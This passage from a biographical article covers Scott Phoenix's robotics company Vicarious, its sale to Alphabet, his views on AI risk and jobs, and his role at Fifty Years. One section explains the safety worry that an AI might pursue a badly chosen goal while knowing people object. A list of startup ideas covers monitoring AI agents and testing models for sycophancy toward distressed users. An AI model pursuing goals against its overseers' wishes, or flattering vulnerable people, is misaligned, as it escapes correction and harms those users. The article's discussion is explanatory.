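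This was very different from Phoenix's view that companies organised around products were bad for long-term research. The comparison with Amazon is also generous. Amazon learned from selling books how to sell other things online, but much of the work on a packing line goes into grippers, conveyors and repairs, which don't obviously bring a company closer to building a human-like mind.

Phoenix thought the way companies bought robots was holding the industry back. He told the business news site PYMNTS in 2020 that it was "like getting a computer in 1965". A customer hired an engineering firm to design a system, waited a year, and got a machine that could do only one thing. According to Vicarious, an average industrial robot was priced for 17.5 years of use at 16 hours a day, six days a week, or about 87,000 hours. Most manufacturers changed their products every year or season, so they could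 not be sure of having work for a robot for that long.

Vicarious therefore offered robots as a service (RaaS). It installed a complete robot line, kept it running and charged per part produced. The company said in *Robots as a Service* (2021) that this spared customers the large initial payment and the risk that the robot would become obsolete. Vicarious took on much of that expense and risk itself, so each new customer would cost it money before bringing any in.

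Vicarious' best-documented customer was Pitney Bowes, which packed and shipped goods for online shops and had trouble finding enough workers. Vicarious reported in its own *Providing 3PLs With A Competitive Edge* (2020) that its robots had cut both the cost per unit and the time per cycle by 35%. The cosmetics retailer Sephora was another customer. Vicarious also developed systems for palletising and for assembling kits of products, and worked with the warehouse-robot company GreyOrange on picking clothes from shelves, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *GreyOrange and Vicarious Launch Autonomous Vertical Picking Solution*.

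Vicarious faced growing competition. In March 2022, FreightWaves reported that Pitney Bowes would spend $23 million on more robots from Ambi Robotics (*Pitney Bowes to expand robotics, deploy AmbiSort tech in e-commerce hubs*). These robots sorted parcels, so they did not necessarily replace any from Vicarious, but the large investment went to another supplier even though Pitney Bowes was the customer Vicarious advertised most.

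Vicarious published no figures for its revenue or the number of robots it had in use. The business-data site Owler estimated annual revenue of $5 million to $25 million and a staff of 100 to 250, though these ranges may be little more than guesses. If they are roughly right, Vicarious was probably losing money, because 100 employees at $300,000 a year each would cost $30 million, before counting any robots.

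### The sale to Alphabet

In April 2022 Intrinsic, Alphabet's robotics software company, announced that it had agreed to buy "the business of Vicarious". Phoenix joined Intrinsic with a group of engineers, roboticists and business staff, while George took a smaller team to DeepMind's research division. The deal separated the robotics business from the long-term research that Phoenix had founded the company to do.

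Neither side disclosed the price. Fifty Years called the sale "a successful acquisition", but it had just hired Phoenix and was introducing him to founders. Vicarious failed to achieve its original purpose. It had not built a human-level AI or a general-purpose robot, and a different approach went on to lead the field. In its defence, Phoenix had said in 2013 that he did not expect full AI before 2028, and the company was sold well before then.

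Whether the sale was a financial success depends mainly on the price. If Vicarious had raised $250 million and sold for less, its investors as a group lost money. They would probably still have done better than the staff, because venture investors usually hold shares that entitle them to their money back before founders and employees receive anything. To judge the scientific result, one would need to know not just the price but whether DeepMind or Intrinsic went on to use RCN, Schema Networks or ideas derived from them, or mainly wanted the people.

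At Intrinsic, Phoenix was both chief product officer and chief revenue officer. Fifty Years said he spent the year integrating Vicarious with Intrinsic and DeepMind. In January 2023 Intrinsic cut about 40 jobs, roughly a fifth of its staff, days before Alphabet announced 12,000 group-wide cuts. It is unclear how many of the 40 had come from Vicarious. Phoenix left in 2023, apparently around the first anniversary of the deal, and joined Fifty Years. He does not seem to have explained publicly why he left, and nothing on record connects his departure to the job cuts.

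Intrinsic continued after Phoenix left. It had also taken on most of the team from Open Robotics, the group behind the Robot Operating System, a widely used set of free software for building robots. In February 2026, according to press reports, Alphabet moved Intrinsic into Google to work more closely with DeepMind.

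## Public positions on AI and work as an investor since 2023

Nearly everything Phoenix has said publicly about the benefits and dangers of AI dates from his years at Vicarious. He wanted human-level AI as soon as possible and thought people exaggerated its dangers, although he signed two statements that called for care. Since 2023 he has worked for a venture firm that helps researchers start AI safety companies, and the firm's publicity is the best guide to his recent views.

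### The case for building it soon

The moral imperative that Phoenix described to Heilbronner was also a reason to hurry, because the benefits of human-level AI would start "the second we do it". Her profile is undated, but she names Marc Benioff as an investor, so she must have written it in or after April 2014.

His usual examples were jobs too dangerous for people. Mangalindan (2015), in *In development*, quoted him on cleaning up the Fukushima reactor, treating Ebola patients and building infrastructure on Mars. These examples support building better robots more strongly than they support building human-level AI, since a remote-controlled machine or one with a few narrow skills could do much of this work.

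By April 2018 he was more restrained. In *The Futurists*, a PBS television interview, he still thought that AGI could in theory solve any problem people could, but added "if one day we're able to invent this thing". Robots excited him more because they were closer than AGI. He said that everything people make is limited by how few people there are and how slowly they work. Vicarious was by then applying its research to robots, which may explain the change of emphasis.

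The interviewers also asked whether a small elite would get the benefits. Phoenix answered that everyone would share them "if I have anything to do with it", and that many other AI developers felt the same. He saw little conflict with profit, because a company can capture some of the economic value of a thriving civilisation. Vicarious was a flexible purpose corporation, which gave him some room to act on this, but one well-intentioned company could not determine who gained from a technology that many companies were developing.

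### Jobs

According to Metis Strategy's summary of an April 2016 interview, Phoenix discussed how AI might replace more jobs than it created, and which new economic and social arrangements could ease the change. The summary does not name the arrangements. That January, his co-founder George had supported one kind, government schemes to soften the effect of automation on displaced workers, in *Artificial Intelligence Is Going to Make the World ‘Thrive’* (2016).

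Two years later, on PBS, Phoenix argued from history instead. He said that for 3,000 years people had built contraptions that let one person do in a couple of hours what had taken five people a day, and that the world now had more people, better lives and more kinds of job than ever. His example was the cash machine, which he said everyone had expected to wipe out bank tellers. By his account, it took over deposits and withdrawals, which earned banks little, and left tellers to sell mortgages and credit cards. This made branches more profitable, so banks opened more of them and employed more tellers.

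The mechanism is real, but Phoenix's account of the outcome was out of date. The numbers of US bank tellers and branches peaked in the late 2000s and had been falling for most of a decade by 2018, as customers moved to online banking. The example also depends on the machine doing only part of the job, but a machine that met Phoenix's definition of AGI could also learn to sell mortgages.

Phoenix was mostly talking about the near future, when he thought robots would still be unable to do much of the work that needs doing, such as construction, where every site is different. When one interviewer, Amy Holmes, asked about a worker in their mid-40s whose job had just disappeared, he replied only that AI was narrower and more incremental than people supposed. But a narrow machine can still eliminate a particular job. He conceded that he didn't know what would happen and that the comfort he took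 from history might be misplaced.

His two positions are compatible if the first was about human-level AI and the second about the machines that come before it.

### Musk's warnings

Elon Musk had invested in Vicarious to keep watch on AI, which he feared. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) quoted Musk's claims that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes" and that the leading AI companies had taken great steps to ensure safety. The magazine asked Vicarious how much time and money it spent guarding against superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Phoenix replied for the company, and the magazine concluded that Vicarious was doing nothing to guard against it.

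The listed topics of an undated Times Tech Podcast interview, *Vicarious founder Scott Phoenix*, include "why Elon Musk is wrong". Phoenix explained why he worried less in an August 2015 interview with the World Economic Forum. He said that "no great thing is ever created suddenly", a line that goes back to Epictetus. He did not expect advances in AI to take the industry by surprise, and he thought a machine that rapidly improved itself would remain science fiction until researchers had done much more basic work.

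He was glad that some scientists studied the dangers of AI, as others study asteroids and viruses, but saw no reason to single AI out. The comparison with asteroids is awkward because astronomers don't create them, while the danger from AI depends largely on what companies like Vicarious do.

In 2016 he told ZDNet that there were once scare stories about steam engines coming to life and taking over towns. He acknowledged that every new technology brought real risks and that developers had to test it to make sure it was safe. He said AI might need more safety work one day, but the research was still at a very early stage.

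On PBS he added that curing cancer or cleaning up radioactive waste takes intelligence but not anger or vengefulness. George made a related argument about a robot asked to dry up spilled water. He wrote that a robot clever enough to find a way to dry the world's oceans would almost certainly be clever enough to understand why that would be a problem.

Neither argument addresses the main worry of AI safety researchers, who feared a machine that would pursue a badly chosen goal very effectively. Such a machine need not be angry or stupid. It might fully understand that people would object to its actions and carry on anyway, because knowing what people want does not make it want the same thing.

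Phoenix also appeared in two documentaries about AI, *Do You Trust This Computer?* (2018) and *MACHINE* (2020). Musk, who also appeared in the first, paid to make it free online for a weekend.

### The open letter and the Asilomar Principles

In January 2015, Phoenix and George signed an open letter on AI safety from the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from a Cambridge research centre, reports over 70 early signatories, including all three founders of DeepMind. More than 11,000 people eventually signed.

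Future of Life Institute's letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) called research on making AI robust and beneficial "important and timely" and recommended more of it. An attached document suggested topics, which according to George ranged from legal frameworks for self-driving cars to verification algorithms. Signatories did not promise to do the research, pay for it or slow down in the meantime. Phoenix could therefore sign the letter and do nothing about superintelligence, though a reader of the letter might have expected more from him.

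Biographical accounts also list him as a signatory of the Asilomar AI Principles, which came out of a January 2017 conference at Asilomar in California. The Future of Life Institute surveyed the people attending and kept 23 principles, each with the support of at least 90% of them. The principles cover much more than the letter does. Among other things, they state that:

- AI developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety
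- people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI
- efforts to plan for and reduce catastrophic risks should match the expected impact of those risks
- systems that can improve or copy themselves need strict safety and control measures
- countries should avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons

These commitments are statements of principle and can't be enforced. Even so, the one on catastrophic risk is hard to reconcile with Phoenix's complaint in 2015 that AI got too much of the world's concern. He expected AI to matter more than the car or the telephone, so even a small chance of it going badly wrong would warrant a lot of effort.

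He was firmest about autonomous weapons, which he called "the worst idea I've heard in a long time" on PBS, and he said there should be laws against them. He opposed letting even a drone with a bow and arrow choose its own targets. He argued that all software has bugs and that an enemy who finds the right one can take over your army.

### Speed against caution

The same argument applies to human-level AI, which would also have bugs if nobody can write software without them. Looking for them would delay the benefits that he thought society had a moral duty to bring about quickly.

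Whether delaying human-level AI is worthwhile depends on how much the delay reduces the danger. About 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. If we assume, very generously, that human-level AI would prevent all of those deaths, a one-year delay would result in the deaths of about 0.75% of the world's population. If a year of safety work lowered the chance that AI would kill everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points, the delay would on average save more lives than it lost, even without counting future generations. The moral imperative therefore supports haste only if the danger is very small or extra time does little to reduce it.

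Phoenix does not seem to have made this comparison. He came closest to an answer when he said that progress would be gradual and that developers should test their systems along the way. This is reasonable for the years before human-level AI, but it is hard to reconcile with his account of the benefits, in which an AI would help cure cancer in hours or days. Once such an AI was running, there would be little time for gradual testing.

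### The 2016 forecast

Phoenix also made a forecast about computing power that one can already check. In 2016 he predicted that by 2031 the fastest computer would perform more operations per second than there were neurons in the neocortex of every living person combined. The world then had about 7.4 billion people, with roughly 20 billion such neurons each:

7.4 × 10⁹ × 20 × 10⁹ ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁰

The result depends on what counts as an operation. The TOP500 ranking of supercomputers uses 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps about 16 significant digits. AI programs can work with much less precision, so their developers often use 16 bits or fewer, which lets a chip do far more operations per second. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do at most about 67 trillion operations per second in 64-bit arithmetic and about 990 trillion in 16-bit.

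The table compares El Capitan, which led the TOP500 in November 2025, with Colossus, a cluster of about 200,000 H100s and similar chips that Musk's company xAI was running that year. The figures for Colossus are estimates based on the number of chips.

| Machine and type of arithmetic | Operations per second | Share of the target |
|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, 64-bit, measured | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | 1% |
| Colossus, 64-bit, theoretical peak | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 9% |
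| Colossus, 16-bit, at 40% of peak | 0.8 × 10²⁰ | 53% |
| Colossus, 16-bit, theoretical peak | 2.0 × 10²⁰ | 134% |

Measured by peak 16-bit speed, Phoenix's forecast came true about six years early, and companies have since built larger AI clusters. Training runs often reach only about 40% of peak speed. At that rate, Colossus would fall short of the forecast, but a cluster two or three times as powerful would meet it.

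By the supercomputer standard, El Capitan would still have to be about 80 times faster in 2026, a gap too wide to close in a year. The record in this ranking rose about 53-fold between spring 2016 and late 2025, and at that pace it would reach the target around 2036. Under Phoenix's own rule of thumb, a thousandfold improvement every ten years, the record would have reached the target by 2028.

The total also depends on what counts as one computer. Colossus, like El Capitan, is many chips on one network, and xAI can use the whole cluster for a single task, so it seems fair to count it as one. Adding together separate data centres that share a task would give an even higher total.

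None of this measures intelligence. A neuron isn't equivalent to one operation per second, because it has thousands of connections, and simulating the signals that pass through them would take many operations. So a computer could pass Phoenix's mark and still have far less processing power than all human brains combined.

### Fifty Years and the missing founders

Fifty Years met Phoenix shortly after he left Alphabet in 2023 and made him its first partner from outside the firm. He helps founders prepare 15-minute pitches and work through hard decisions. He covers AI and other fields, including energy, biology and space.

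Phoenix asked his new colleagues how many people a year could found a company that tackled one of the world's biggest problems. They estimated more than 10,000, about 300 times as many as the firm backs each year. He then took on a ten-year project to close the gap between the people who could start a deep tech company, meaning one built on new science or engineering, and those who do.

The firm did not publish the calculation behind its estimate. Even if the number is right, some of these people may have good reasons to stay in research, and those who need persuading may make worse founders than those who start a company unprompted.

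Fifty Years still called Phoenix a partner when it advertised his talk for its AI programme, probably in 2025. There is no public sign that he has left, but also no source from late 2026 confirming that he is still a partner.

### The 5050 AI track

5050 is Fifty Years' training programme for scientists and engineers who might start companies, and its AI track is for people who want to work on safe and aligned AI. Aligned AI does what people intend. The firm describes the course as 13 weeks long, although its FAQ gives 16. Participants spend three or four hours a week on workshops and meetings with partners, and attend a three-day camp. They can keep their jobs or continue their studies.

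The course is free, and the firm takes no shares. It says it wants more such companies to exist whether or not it invests in them, though the course also gives it an early look at possible investments. The autumn 2025 course ran in San Francisco, Boston and online, and the firm ran a London version with the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research. The mentors included OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and Phoenix's former business partner, Dileep George.

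In September 2025 the firm published five ideas for companies, in Fifty Years' *Build an Aligned AI Future*:

- "Mission Control for Agents" would monitor groups of AI agents that work together. A first trial might have one model attack, another defend and a third judge.
- "Hugging Face for Mech-Interp" would sell tools for seeing what happens inside a model and changing its behaviour by editing its internal activity. Anthropic had demonstrated the technique in 2024 with Golden Gate Claude, a model that kept bringing conversations round to the bridge.
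- "Fort Knox for Models" would run data centres secure enough to keep hostile states from stealing an AI model.
- "Space Airlock for Models" would let outside researchers test a company's model while making it hard for them to copy it.
- "Psychic Shield for Models" would test how models respond to people in distress, for example whether they agree too readily or fail to refer someone for help.

The business case is that AI companies and their customers need these services anyway, and a specialist can spread the cost over several clients. Banks and hospitals, for instance, might pay for a model whose decisions they could inspect.

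Fifty Years itself warns on its page for the course that market forces favour shipping models faster over "long-term human flourishing", and that safety isn't keeping up. The firm's answer is to find products that are both safe and profitable.

This should work best where the buyer would bear the loss. An AI company has a strong reason to stop thieves from copying its model, but less reason to pay for tests that might show its chatbot harming vulnerable users, unless it fears lawsuits, regulators or bad publicity. A testing company that depends on AI companies for income may also hesitate to fail their models. Tools that make groups of agents reliable enough to sell would help companies deploy them sooner, so a safety business can add to the speed that the firm complains about.

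There are no published results for the AI track's 2025 participants, or for the course due to start in March 2026. Fifty Years reports that 340 people have been through 5050 as a whole, that they started 78 companies, and that 95% raised early funding. It does not say whether the 95% refers to all the companies or only to those that sought money. The firm was already citing 78 companies when it launched the AI track, and the companies it names work mainly in biology, energy and manufacturing. The figures are therefore little evidence of whether AI safety companies can support themselves financially.

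Phoenix's documented part in the AI track is small. According to Fifty Years' event notice, *Building An Aligned AI Future*, he gave an online talk on choosing what to build "as we race toward AGI". The talk covered what would become worthless or more valuable on the way to AGI, which physical bottlenecks would remain, and why most AI start-ups were building the wrong thing. The firm does not credit him with the five company ideas or with running the course.

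Phoenix does not seem to have published his own statement about AI risk in 2025 or 2026, so it is hard to tell whether his view has changed. Promoting AI safety companies is very different from doing nothing about superintelligence. But he acknowledged in 2016 that AI might one day need more safety work, and he may have decided that the time had come.
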